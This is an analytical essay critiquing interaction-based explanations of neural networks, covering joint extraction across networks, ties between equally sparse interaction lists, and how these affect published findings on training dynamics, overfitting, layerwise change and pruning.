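The network outputs 1 on the full input and 0 when only variables 1 and 2 are unmasked. The Shapley value and the Shapley-Taylor index reproduce the first output but not the second, and the Shapley interaction index reproduces neither. The Shapley-Taylor index matches the network's output on every masked sample only if the network has no interactions above order k.

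*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* measured these mismatches on a five-layer network trained on the television news data. The mean squared error was 125.5 for Shapley values, 6,231.2 for the Shapley interaction index, and, for the Shapley-Taylor index, 182.0 with k = 2 and 177.7 with k = 3. For AND effects it was almost zero, as universal matching guarantees.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Shapley interaction index was not designed to add up in this way. If we know its value for every group, we can still recover all the AND effects by starting with the largest group and subtracting its share from the smaller ones. Information is lost only when an analyst reports part of the index, such as the values for pairs.

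These summaries also depend on the choice of baseline. Ren and colleagues give the example of the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) on the input (3, 4). With baselines of 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, both variables have a Shapley value of w/2. With baselines of 1 for both, x₁ has a value of −w and x₂ has a value of 0, so x₂ appears to contribute nothing even though the function depends on it.

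## Does requiring agreement between networks pick out the right set?

After their restart experiment, Chen and colleagues concluded that sparsity alone cannot identify a network's patterns, and added a second requirement. They consider an interaction more faithful if several networks trained for the same task share it on the same input than if it appears in only one network. Their method, joint extraction, searches for short lists of interactions that the networks share.

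### How joint extraction works

The method takes one input and two or more networks. Each network keeps its own masked outputs and its own split γ, so each still gets its own list of effects, which matches its outputs apart from the error terms. Only the penalty links the networks:

1. For each group of variables, find the largest absolute AND effect in any of the networks, and the largest absolute OR effect.
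2. Add up these largest effects over all groups.
3. Add α times the ordinary L1 penalty of every network, where α is a number from 0 to 1.
4. Adjust all the splits together to minimise the total.

With a superscript (i) for the i-th network, the total is

$$\sum_{S}\Big(\max_i |I^{(i)}_{\text{and}}(S)| + \max_i |I^{(i)}_{\text{or}}(S)|\Big) + \alpha \sum_i \sum_{S}\Big(|I^{(i)}_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I^{(i)}_{\text{or}}(S)|\Big)$$

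If the first network has an AND effect of 2 for the words "cold" and "wet", the second network can have an effect of up to 2 for the same words without increasing the sum in step 2. If the second network has an effect of 2 for a group of words that the first network doesn't use, the sum rises by 2.

Step 3 is there because the sum of largest effects ignores all but the largest effect in each group. An optimiser could therefore use many of the smaller effects, without penalty, to reduce the largest ones, which would leave both networks with long, redundant lists. The α term penalises these smaller effects.

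For two networks, an effect of size 1 adds 1 + α to the penalty if the other network has no effect for that group, but only α if the other network already has an effect at least as large. These penalties are 1.2 and 0.2 when α = 0.2, and 2 and 1 when α = 1. The method therefore always penalizes shared effects less, and α controls the ratio between the two penalties.

Chen and colleagues say this objective is hard to optimise, so they write each network's split as a common part plus a part of its own:

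$$\gamma_T^{(i)} = \bar\gamma_T + \hat\gamma_T^{(i)}$$

The method caps each network's own part of γ at half the average gap between the network's outputs on full and fully masked inputs. The cap is based on the assumption that well-trained networks divide their outputs between AND and OR in similar ways. But it is fairly loose. If both networks have an average gap of 6, their values of γ for the same masked sample can still differ by 6.

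The joint objective is convex, like the ordinary one, because the maximum of several convex functions is convex. It can therefore also have a flat bottom with many equally good solutions.

### Three pairs of networks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three pairs.

| Networks | Inputs | Output explained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and BERT-large | Film-review sentences from SST-2 | Log odds of the correct sentiment |
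| LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, two language models from Meta | Opening words of documents in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset | Log odds of the next word |
| ResNet-20 and VGG-16, two image classifiers | Handwritten digits from MNIST | Score for the digit 3, before conversion to a probability |

In all three pairs, the two networks' strongest interactions overlapped more after joint extraction than after minimising each network's L1 penalty separately. The joint lists were slightly less sparse. Interactions among few variables were more likely to be shared than those among many. The interactions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 matched closely despite the networks' different architectures, which led Chen and colleagues to suggest that a task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" on which well-trained networks converge.

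Their most detailed example compares the two BERT networks' lists of 50 interactions for the review of *The Ring*.

| Extraction | Shared | Only in BERT-base's list | Only in BERT-large's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, each network separately | 16 | 34 | 34 |
| Joint | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Two random lists of 50 out of 2,048 interactions would share about one, so even the separate lists overlap far more than they would by chance. But the increase from 16 to 25 comes from the objective, because the networks, the sentence and the masked outputs were the same in both rows.

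The 16 shared interactions may also partly reflect the starting values of γ. The two networks shared 32 per cent of their lists, while two runs on the same network from random starts shared only about 16 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the restart lists were longer and the 32 per cent comes from one sentence. Still, lists from two different networks would not normally overlap more than lists from two runs on the same network. If both extractions for *The Ring* began from the same γ, such as zero, they may have settled many ties the same way.

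Chen and colleagues also varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 for the two BERT networks. As α rose, the lists shared fewer interactions, while their sparsity hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the sum of largest effects improves generalisation without much loss of sparsity. The drop in shared interactions also follows from the penalties described above, since a higher α means a smaller reduction in the penalty for sharing. The steady sparsity suggests that the redundancy problem at α = 0 was less serious in practice than they feared.

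### Why sharing might indicate a real pattern

The argument for shared interactions starts from overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not help on new data. Chen and colleagues expect different networks to learn the same useful patterns but different accidental ones. If so, an interaction found in several networks is more likely to be useful than one found in a single network, which may be an accident of that network's training.

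They use a similar argument to explain why the two BERT networks shared fewer interactions than the larger language models. In their experience, networks first learn new interactions and later forget incorrect ones, and small networks are less able to finish forgetting. In support, they report that LLaMA and Aquila-7B, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also had much more similar interactions than the BERT pair. However, the BERT networks classified sentiment, whereas LLaMA and OPT-1.3B predicted the next word, so the difference in tasks could explain part of that gap.

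Different networks can also learn the same accidental correlation. Both BERT networks learned sentiment from SST-2. If a film title occurs mostly in negative reviews in that dataset, both networks could learn to treat the title as negative, and they would share that interaction.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by training two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, so an accident in one half was less likely to affect both networks. They called an interaction of the first network generalisable if it was also salient in the second. They found that 42.7 per cent of the first network's positive effect and 31.6 per cent of its negative effect were generalisable. The share was over 70 per cent for single variables but 32.75 per cent for groups of six.

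More than half of the positive effect and about two-thirds of the negative effect were therefore found only in the first network. These effects may well come from overfitting, but they are still part of the sum that reproduces that network's outputs. Suppose a classifier wrongly rates a favourable review as negative because it has learned a misleading association with the film's title. A second network that rates the review correctly would probably lack the interaction that explains the mistake. Keeping only the shared interactions would then remove the one needed to investigate it.

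Requiring networks to share patterns is thus a reasonable way to find patterns that are useful for a task, but it is less suitable for finding the patterns that a particular network uses.

### One network with two companions

Joint extraction can also change how a network's own patterns are expressed. Network A computes the earlier sum x₁ + x₂, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. Its L1 penalty is 2 whether the list contains the pair x₁ and x₂ or the pair x₁∧x₂ and x₁∨x₂.

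Network A can be paired with either network B or network C. B outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the masked samples that keep no variables, only x₁, only x₂, and both, so its only L1 minimiser is x₁∧x₂. C outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the same samples, which equals x₁. The table gives the joint penalty for each combination.

| Companion | A described as x₁ and x₂ | A described as x₁∧x₂ and x₁∨x₂ |
|---|---|---|
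| B (x₁∧x₂) | 3 + 3α | 2 + 3α |
| C (x₁) | 2 + 3α | 3 + 3α |

The second description has a lower objective value when the companion is B, because the two networks share the AND effect, while the first has a lower value when the companion is C, because they share the effect of x₁.

No other combination can do better. The sum of largest effects can't be less than A's own minimum penalty of 2, and the two networks' ordinary penalties can't add up to less than 2 + 1 = 3. The cheaper description reaches both limits. For any positive α, another solution would also have to reach both. This requires the companion to keep its own single effect and A to have an effect at least as large for the same group, and only the cheaper description satisfies that. (An effect of a single variable can still carry either an AND or an OR label.)

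Joint extraction has therefore removed the tie without using any information about A. A reader would learn that A depends on two patterns involving both variables if the extraction is done with B, but that the variables act separately if it is done with C, even though A's outputs are the same in both cases.

The tie can also remain if both networks have it. Suppose the companion is an exact copy of A. The total is 2 + 4α whether both copies use separate effects or both use the AND and the OR. The two lists agree completely whichever solution the optimiser returns. This could easily happen with real networks, since two sentiment classifiers may both just add up the contributions of two favourable words. Complete agreement between their lists would then not show which of the two descriptions is right.

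### When the discount creates agreement

With more than two networks, the discount can replace even lists that are unique. In the example below, four networks each have a single pattern over the same two variables. The outputs are again for the samples that keep no variables, {1}, {2} and {1,2}.

| Network's pattern | Outputs | {1} in joint list | {2} in joint list | AND in joint list | OR in joint list |
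|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| x₂ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| x₁∧x₂ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| x₁∨x₂ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

When the lists are extracted separately, each network's list contains one effect of size 1, and the four lists share no interactions. Their joint penalty is 4 + 4α. The lists in the table also match every output exactly, but each contains all four interactions. No effect is larger than ½, so the sum of largest effects falls to 2 and the joint penalty is 2 + 8α, which is lower whenever α is below ½.

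Joint extraction with a small α would therefore make four networks with entirely different patterns appear to share all their interactions. It would also replace each network's unique one-effect list with a list of four effects. The signs differ between networks, but the penalty uses only absolute values, and Chen and colleagues' overlap measure also ignores signs.

The joint-extraction experiments used pairs of networks, for which the discount is smaller. For any two of the four networks in this example, every positive α recovers the single-effect lists. The example therefore shows a risk of adding more networks, but it is not evidence that the published lists contain such artefacts.

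The number of interactions shared between networks is a poor test of joint extraction, because the method itself lowers the penalty for shared interactions. A higher number confirms that the optimiser responded to the lower penalty. Testing whether the extra shared interactions are more faithful requires other evidence.

Each network has only one AND-only list, so the overlap between two networks' AND-only lists does not need to be discounted for how their outputs are split. Chen and colleagues found less overlap between these lists than between the joint ones. However, low overlap could reflect the weaknesses of an AND-only vocabulary as well as real differences between the networks.

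### Do large language models share interactions?

Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models in August 2026:

- Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B
- Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B

The DeepSeek models are Llama and Qwen models retrained on answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the target was a next token that both models gave the highest probability. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. Zhang and colleagues report a high proportion of shared effects, especially for single variables and pairs, but draw no strong conclusions about groups of eight to ten variables because these were so rare.

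These figures probably come from joint extraction. Zhang and colleagues describe a general method that minimises the L1 penalty of one network, but they say they followed earlier work to extract the interactions shared between language models, and they cite the paper that introduced joint extraction. They do not give the joint objective or a value for α. If they did use joint extraction, the discount would have raised the proportion of shared effects by an unknown amount. The VGG-16 test uses the same definition of sharing, so its percentages may be too high for the same reason.

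Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, a study from two months earlier. They compared more than a dozen open-weight language models, including members of the Qwen and LLaMA families, Gemma-3-12B and BERT-large. They minimised the ordinary L1 penalty for each model separately, so their method did not favour interactions shared between models. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles), and treated ten words in each prompt as variables. For each pair of models, they chose a target token that ranked highly in both.

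The models shared few interactions by count, between 2 and 22, while 58 to 78 were not shared. These numbers are consistent with a list of 80 interactions per model, of which 2.5 to 27.5 per cent would be shared. Two random lists of 80 would have about three groups in common, with matching signs for about half of those. The least similar models therefore agreed about as much as expected by chance, and the most similar ones agreed far more.

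The shared interactions tended to be stronger and to involve fewer words than the unshared ones. Lou and colleagues measured the importance of the shared interactions by summing the shared and unshared effects separately, then dividing the absolute value of the shared sum by the total of both absolute values. For the more advanced models, this ratio was between 61.0 and 77.5 per cent on the financial texts. They describe this as more than two-thirds of the prediction score, although 61.0 per cent is less than two-thirds.

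The measure sums the shared and unshared effects separately before comparing them, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and add up to 3, while the unshared effects are +10 and −9. The unshared sum is 1, so the measure gives 75 per cent. But the shared effects make up only 3 of the 22 units of total strength, or 14 per cent. As in the pruning study, effects that cancel on the full input can still matter on masked samples.

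Lou and colleagues also found that advanced models were more similar to each other than older or weaker ones such as BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B. They suggest that better models converge on common patterns. The low similarity of BERT and RoBERTa on next-token prediction could also come from their training, because they learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, not to continue a text. The study used forty prompts, which is too few for a general claim about language models, and Lou and colleagues call it exploratory.

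The best-supported finding is that separately trained language models often agree on a small number of strong, low-order interactions when they predict the same token. This agreement does not depend on joint extraction, but it may depend partly on the shared extraction procedure, because two optimisers with the same starting values tend to resolve similar ties in the same way. Lou and colleagues do not specify the starting values in their published algorithm.

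Joint extraction has not become standard even within the group. Li and colleagues minimise the ordinary L1 penalty in their pruning study, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) does the same for supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). This makes sense for studies of how one network changes, because extracting the lists from before and after the change jointly would apply the discount and make the change look smaller.

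### Do the same interactions recur across inputs?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for interactions that recur across inputs to the same network. They used 50 photographs of people wearing glasses from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and 100 point clouds of motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects. They could match interactions between inputs because the same nine parts were marked by hand on every face, and another nine on every motorbike.

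For each network, they collected the 100 interactions that were salient in the most inputs and called this collection a dictionary. On average, the dictionary contained 83.0 per cent of an input's salient interactions for the faces and 68.7 per cent for the motorbikes.

Nine parts allow only about 1,000 possible interactions, so a dictionary of 100 contains about a tenth of them. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention separate test inputs. If they built and tested the dictionary on the same inputs, the measured coverage is somewhat too high, because they chose interactions that were frequent in those inputs.

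If each of the 50 faces had 20 salient interactions chosen at random, a dictionary of the 100 most frequent would cover about 30 per cent of them. On new faces, the same dictionary would cover about 10 per cent. The reported 83.0 per cent is much higher than either, so random lists can't explain it. But part of the recurrence may come from a general tendency towards low-order interactions. Nine parts form only 45 groups of one or two, which give at most 90 AND and OR interactions, so a dictionary of 100 has room for all of them. Random lists with the same mix of orders as each face's actual list would be a fairer baseline.

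Even a perfect result would not settle which of the equivalent lists to choose. Suppose a network adds 1 to its output for the left eye and 1 for the right eye in every photograph. One extraction might always return the two separate effects, while another might always return the AND and the OR of the two eyes. Either pair would recur in 100 per cent of the photographs. The dictionary built from each extraction would cover all of that extraction's salient interactions and none of the other's.

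High coverage is good evidence that the network's masked outputs have a similar structure across inputs, and that the procedure describes this structure consistently. If coverage is high, the lists are unlikely to reflect mainly noise peculiar to each input. A harder test would be to build the dictionary from half of the photographs with one set of starting values, then measure its coverage on the other half with different starting values. If an interaction recurred across both halves, its recurrence would at least not be due to using the same starting values.

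## Which findings about a network survive a change of set?

Some properties of a network depend only on its masked outputs, so they are the same for every exact list of interactions. Others depend on which of several tied lists the optimiser returned. The Shanghai group has used extracted lists to study how networks learn, overfit and respond to pruning, and its findings involve both kinds of property.

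### What every list agrees on

A variable's Shapley value is the same for every exact list of interactions because it depends only on the masked outputs. It is the average change in output from unmasking the variable, over every order of unmasking the variables one at a time. Splitting each interaction's effect equally among its variables gives the same value, even for a list that mixes AND and OR interactions, because the variables in an OR are as interchangeable as those in an AND.

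The three-variable tie shows what this agreement can hide.

| | Single variables + triple AND | Triple OR + pairwise ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of the four effects | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3 |
| Shapley value of each variable | 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3 |
| Share of strength at order 1 | 75% | 0% |
| L1 penalty | 4 | 4 |

An analyst would rank the variables by importance the same way from either list, but would reach opposite conclusions about whether the variables have effects of their own.

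An error tolerance barely affects the Shapley value. The value is an average of differences between two outputs, so if each output may be off by τ, the value can change by at most 2τ. By comparison, the AND-only effect of a group of six input variables can change by up to 64τ.

Lists that also minimise the L1 penalty have more in common. Their effects add up to v(N) − v(∅), and the absolute sizes of their effects add up to the minimum penalty P*. Together these two sums fix the total positive strength and the total negative strength. If v(N) − v(∅) is 6 and P* is 10, every minimal list has positive effects totalling 8 and negative effects totalling −2. The lists can place these effects at different orders, but the overall amount of cancellation is the same. (With a tolerance of τ, each total can vary by up to τ in either direction.)

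The number of salient interactions can vary between minimal lists. For the network that adds ten variables, a threshold of 2 per cent of the gap is 0.2. At that threshold, the obvious list has ten salient interactions and the tied list of 100 small effects has none.

### How far ties can move the orders

Two tied sets can also split their strength differently between "low" and "high" orders. In the inclusion-exclusion exchange for four variables, four single effects plus four triple ANDs equal one OR over all four variables plus six pairwise ANDs plus one AND over all four. Each effect has size 1.

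| Order | Strength in first list | Strength in second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

Both lists fit exactly and have the minimum penalty of 8. In their pruning study, Li and colleagues count orders one to three as low and orders above three as high. By that rule, none of the first list's strength is high-order, compared with 25 per cent of the second's.

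A tie between minimal lists can make a network that just adds up variables with positive weights look pairwise, but no minimal list for such a network contains an interaction above order two. For any two variables, when everything else is masked, the pair adds exactly what its members add separately, so the AND effect of the pair must equal the sum of all OR effects whose groups contain the pair. When everything else is unmasked, the OR effect of the pair must equal the sum of all AND effects whose groups contain it. Because no minimal list for this network has negative effects, both equalities can hold only if every larger group has an effect of zero.

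An OR over k variables expands into ANDs over at most k variables. So if the AND-only list has a non-zero effect for a group of six variables, every exact list must contain at least one interaction of order six or above. Allowing a tolerance τ quickly weakens this guarantee, because the AND-only effect must then exceed 64τ.

After finding P*, solving two more linear programs per input would give the smallest and largest total strength at orders four and above among all minimal lists. The total strength is a linear function over these lists because no effect is positive in one minimal list and negative in another. If one network's whole range lay above another's, the first network would have the larger total whichever minimal lists were chosen.

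### Two phases of training

In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked the orders of interactions during training in image classifiers, the language model BERT and the point-cloud network DGCNN. For images, they chose ten patches at random as variables. They minimised the L1 penalty to find γ and counted an effect as salient if it reached 3 per cent of the average gap. At each stage of training, they added up the absolute values of the salient effects of each order and normalised the totals, because outputs grow a great deal during training.

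Before training, most of the strength was at medium orders. In the first phase, the strength at medium and high orders shrank towards zero while low-order strength grew. In the second phase, the networks gained interactions of steadily increasing order. This phase began at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss started to grow, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues found the same two phases in their August 2026 update. They trained a VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs (passes through the training data) and extracted interactions from 200 validation images, one per category. After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was at orders one and two. Their threshold was 2 per cent, so the pattern does not depend on the 3 per cent threshold of the earlier work.

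The direction of these changes probably survives a change of list. Both studies applied one procedure throughout training, and the shift from medium orders to mostly single variables and pairs is large. Ties alone could explain the changes only if the procedure resolved them one way at the start, another way after a few epochs, and then gradually back again. The exact shape of each distribution and the point at which a particular order appears are less likely to survive.

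An unfinished optimisation could also exaggerate the second phase. If the optimiser takes a fixed number of steps of limited size, it may stop further from the minimum when the outputs are larger. Normalising the effects afterwards would not correct this, and the leftover effects could look like complex patterns learned late in training. Comparing each list's penalty with P* at an early and a late checkpoint would test this. Zhang and colleagues report neither this comparison nor an extraction with a different split in their main text or methods.

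### Decay-shaped and spindle-shaped distributions

In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that interactions that carry over to new data have a decay-shaped distribution over orders, with most strength at the lowest orders, while those that do not carry over have a spindle-shaped distribution, with most strength at the middle orders.

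They trained image classifiers and BERT-Medium past the point of overfitting. To make overfitting more visible, they gave random labels to 1 per cent of the training images in some datasets and 5 per cent in a dataset of bird photographs. They extracted interactions among ten variables from 50 test samples per network. They used the L1 penalty to find γ and set both the tolerance and the threshold to 2 per cent of the average gap. The strength added during overfitting was spindle-shaped.

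In a second test, they added random noise to a trained network's parameters or a small adversarial perturbation (a change designed to affect the output) to its input. They then subtracted the new interaction effects from the old ones. The differences were again spindle-shaped and grew with the amount of noise.

Cheng and colleagues' formula for the spindle makes the strength at order m proportional to the number of groups of m variables. With ten variables, the numbers of groups at orders one to ten are 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1, so the strength peaks at order five. They derive the formula by assuming that non-generalisable effects behave like Gaussian noise, then add two adjustable parameters to fit trained networks.

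This shape can also come from the extraction. Suppose noise changed none of the outputs, but the optimiser returned the first list in the four-variable example before the noise and the second list after it. Subtracting one list from the other would give total differences of 4, 6, 4 and 2 at orders one to four, which looks like a small spindle. Leftovers from random starting values of γ would look similar. With ten variables, these values put about 93 per cent of their strength at orders four and above, with a peak at order six.

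Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Ties don't explain why the differences grew with the noise. Leftovers from the starting values should also have appeared at the end of normal learning, but the same procedure gave decay-shaped distributions then. Most likely, the networks' outputs really became more irregular, and the extraction affected the distributions' shape in some unknown way.

Cheng and colleagues describe the interactions learned during overfitting as mutually offsetting, meaning that positive and negative effects largely cancel. Testing this claim doesn't require a shape, because total cancellation is the same for every minimal list. One could compare P* with |v(N) − v(∅)| throughout training. Testing whether these effects belong to medium orders still requires the range calculation. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat their analysis with another minimal list.

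They also tested generalisation more directly by averaging each interaction's effect over training samples and over test samples, then measuring the overlap between the two averages. The overlap fell as the order of the interactions rose. Some decline is likely even if a network treats both sets alike, because high-order effects are noisier and averaging over a limited number of samples leaves some noise. Comparing two random halves of the training samples would show how much of the decline comes from noise.

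BERT-Medium was an exception to the expected pattern. Its interactions were already mostly low-order at the start, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its earlier training on a large body of text. They also say their theory describes a general trend and can't classify individual interactions, so a fifth-order interaction is not necessarily a product of overfitting.

### Confusing samples

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, used the same idea to classify individual inputs. They call a training sample confusing if high-order, mutually offsetting interactions emerge on it during overfitting. They found γ with an L1-type loss and used a threshold of 2 per cent of the average gap.

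Samples with the highest loss tended to have many high-order interactions, while easy samples had mostly low-order ones. However, some samples had a high loss because the network had few interactions for them.

The study's main claim is that a network's confusing samples depend mostly on the parameters of its early layers, and much less on its later layers or architecture. Two networks with different early-layer parameters had completely different sets of confusing samples, even if they had the same architecture, the same training data and similar accuracy.

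The confusing samples depend much more on the early layers than on the later ones. Random differences between extractions would not explain this, so comparing two networks' confusing samples gives some information about the networks, even though those differences could make the samples look unrelated.

However, the masking method may favour this result. For images, Zhang and colleagues masked features inside the network rather than pixels. The layers before the mask produce those features, so two networks have the same variables to mask only if they share these early layers. Some of the apparent influence of the early layers could therefore come from the choice of variables. Repeating the experiment with masked pixels would show whether it does.

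Ties matter less here than in studies of individual interactions, because a confusing sample is defined by both order and cancellation, and only order depends on which minimal list is chosen. Ranking samples by P* minus |v(N) − v(∅)| would measure cancellation without choosing a list. If that ranking produced the same split between early and late layers, the finding would be much stronger.

The absolute number of interactions is harder to rely on. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that limits the number of salient interactions to an amount proportional to n^κ/τ, where n is the number of variables and τ is the threshold, and they put κ between 0.9 and 1.2. Ren and colleagues cite the same theorem but put κ between 1.9 and 2.2. For ten variables, n^κ is between 8 and 16 with the first range and between 79 and 158 with the second.

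### Changes from layer to layer

In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked which interactions appear and disappear as an input passes through a network. An inner layer has no single output to explain, so they trained a linear classifier on each layer's features and used its log odds for the correct class. They learned γ to get the sparsest list of interactions, and allowed an error in each masked output of up to 4 per cent of the layer's gap for that input.

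They found about 21.8 salient interactions per image at the final layer for MNIST and 45.6 for CIFAR-10. They report that in most networks, the early and middle layers build the final layer's interactions along with many redundant ones, which later layers remove.

The counts of 21.8 and 45.6 come from particular lists, and tied lists could give different counts. The difference between the datasets is more informative, since the same procedure found about twice as many interactions for photographs as for handwritten digits.

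The layerwise comparison is also complicated by an allowed error that changes from layer to layer. If an early layer's classifier has low confidence on the full image, its small gap gives it a tight error limit, however much its masked outputs vary. Some of the "redundant" interactions could come from this rule. Basing each layer's error limit on the spread of its masked outputs would be fairer.

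Switches between tied lists would inflate the counts of both new and forgotten interactions. Cheng and colleagues report that neighbouring layers usually have similar interactions. This suggests that such switches are not common enough to hide the overall continuity, though some could still occur.

Cheng and colleagues also added small amounts of noise to the input and found that low-order effects were more consistent than high-order ones. This helps check whether an effect depends on accidental details of the input, but not whether another minimal list would contain it, because the optimiser may break the tie between minimal lists the same way each time.

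### Pruning

ResNet-56 and VGG-19, both trained on CIFAR-10, were the two image classifiers that lost most of their high-order strength without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues then removed more parameters until accuracy collapsed.

| Stage | Share of parameters removed | Accuracy | Low-order strength preserved | High-order strength preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of phase 1 | 14.6% (ResNet-56), 59.8% (VGG-19) | 92.1% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
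| End of phase 2 | 39.7% (ResNet-56), 77.4% (VGG-19) | 10.3% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Removing still more parameters in a third phase changed little, because few interactions were left. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give an accuracy of 10 per cent.

The researchers also removed single blocks or some of the feature dimensions from ten larger networks, four of them language models. The networks kept about 0.7 of their low-order strength when this did little harm to performance, and about 0.4 when it did serious harm. High-order strength was low in both cases, at 0.15 and 0.10.

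The extraction handled ties more carefully than the ordinary L1 method does. Li and colleagues use the ordinary method for a single network, but their appendix describes a joint extraction for comparing networks, such as an original and a pruned one. They adopt it because Chen and colleagues had found that interactions are sensitive to γ. In the joint extraction, an effect of size 1 adds 2 to the penalty if only one network has it. If the other network has an effect of the same size for the same interaction, that adds only 1 more when the signs agree and 2 more when they are opposite.

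The joint penalty removes one source of false changes. If pruning left every masked output the same, the penalty would be lowest when both networks had identical lists of interactions, so a completed optimisation would show no interactions as removed. When the outputs do change, the discount for shared interactions probably leads the method to understate the loss of interactions.

But the original network is paired with a different pruned version at each pruning level, so the preserved shares may be shares of different lists. Li and colleagues also do not state how large an effect must be to belong to a list. An effect that fell from 2 to 0.05 would count as preserved under a low threshold and as removed under a higher one.

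Ties alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.82 and 0.30. Noise is a more serious alternative. Small irregular changes in the outputs affect high-order effects most, so pruning could appear to remove complex patterns first even if it only made the outputs slightly irregular. One could test this by perturbing the inputs of the unpruned network until its masked outputs changed about as much as they did under pruning, then measuring the preserved shares in the same way. Li and colleagues include no such control and did not repeat the study with another minimal list.

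The finding about low-order interactions is better supported because it is tied to accuracy, which does not depend on any list of interactions. Low-order strength stayed high while accuracy was high, and both collapsed in the second phase. But this is a correlation, and a network whose accuracy falls to chance has probably lost most of its regular behaviour by any measure.

In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting parameters and penalised interactions that did not transfer between them. VGG-16 and AlexNet (an older image classifier) trained this way kept their accuracy at higher pruning levels than the same networks trained normally. Accuracy can be measured without relying on any list of interactions, so this is good evidence that the penalty is useful, whichever list the method used. It does not show that the penalised interactions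 were the reason, because a penalty that only made the two networks' outputs more alike might have had the same effect.

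## What would make one set the network's primitives?

The Shanghai group calls salient interactions a network's "primitives", "concepts", "inference patterns" or "knowledge", depending on the paper. Its members agree that these interactions should be few and should reproduce the network's outputs on masked inputs, but they disagree about whether that is enough to make them the network's primitives.

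### Arguments within the Shanghai group

In their 2024 proof of sparsity, Ren and colleagues base their case for primitives mainly on those two properties. They argue that if a few effects predict a network's output under any masking of the input, those effects can count as the patterns behind its inference. They leave aside whether the patterns resemble human concepts. On the paper's project page, they call the definition of a network's primitives "still an open problem". Cheng and colleagues are less cautious in their layerwise study, saying that the two properties mathematically justify treating interactions as the network's knowledge.

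Alongside the sparsity proof, Ren and colleagues argue that salient interactions must recur across inputs, because otherwise the network would encode an enormous number of patterns. But each input could have its own interactions without violating sparsity or universal matching. A thousand sentences with 50 salient interactions each could involve 50,000 different interactions, and each sentence's list would still be short and accurate. Evidence of recurrence has to come from measurements, such as the dictionaries of face and motorbike interactions.

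In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang found that salient interactions often recurred across inputs and networks, and that the same interaction tended to push different inputs towards the same class. In their study of training, Ren and colleagues list sparsity, universal matching, recurrence across inputs and this consistent push towards one class as the four properties that make the explanation faithful.

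Both of the tied lists for x₁ + x₂ can have all four properties, so the properties can't decide between them.

Ren and colleagues present the four properties as a reply to outside critics of post hoc explanations, which researchers construct after a network is trained. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations could do harm in high-stakes decisions, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who called the use of post hoc explanations in medical decisions a false hope. Ren and colleagues also accept that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. A limited search found no published criticism from outside the group aimed specifically at AND-OR primitives.

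The most direct objection comes from Chen and colleagues, who are part of the group. They write that their study "does not yet deem" interactions faithful primitives, because there is no standard way to split the outputs between AND and OR, and because an interaction found in one network is not guaranteed to appear in another trained for the same task. They suggest that an interaction found in only one network may be a signal without a clear meaning.

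Their remedy, joint extraction, uses a stricter definition that requires a generalisable primitive to be salient in every network compared. An interaction that is salient in only nine out of ten networks would not qualify. Whether an interaction counts therefore depends partly on which other networks the analyst includes.

Zhang and colleagues made an even stronger claim in August 2026. They describe interactions as patterns that the whole network encodes, and suggest that these may be more fundamental than individual neurons because they transfer between inputs and models. In their discussion, however, they call interactions a "powerful analytical lens" and grant that they are neither the only possible representation nor fully equivalent to the function the network computes. This is a sensible defence of using the method to study networks, but it gives no reason to treat one of several tied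 lists as the network's own.

### What the sparsity theorems limit

The 2024 theorem concerns AND-only lists. In it, ū(m) is the average output over all masked samples with m unmasked variables, measured relative to the output on the fully masked sample. The theorem has three conditions. The order of interactions is capped, ū(m) never falls as m rises, and masking lowers ū(m) at a limited rate: for some positive p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

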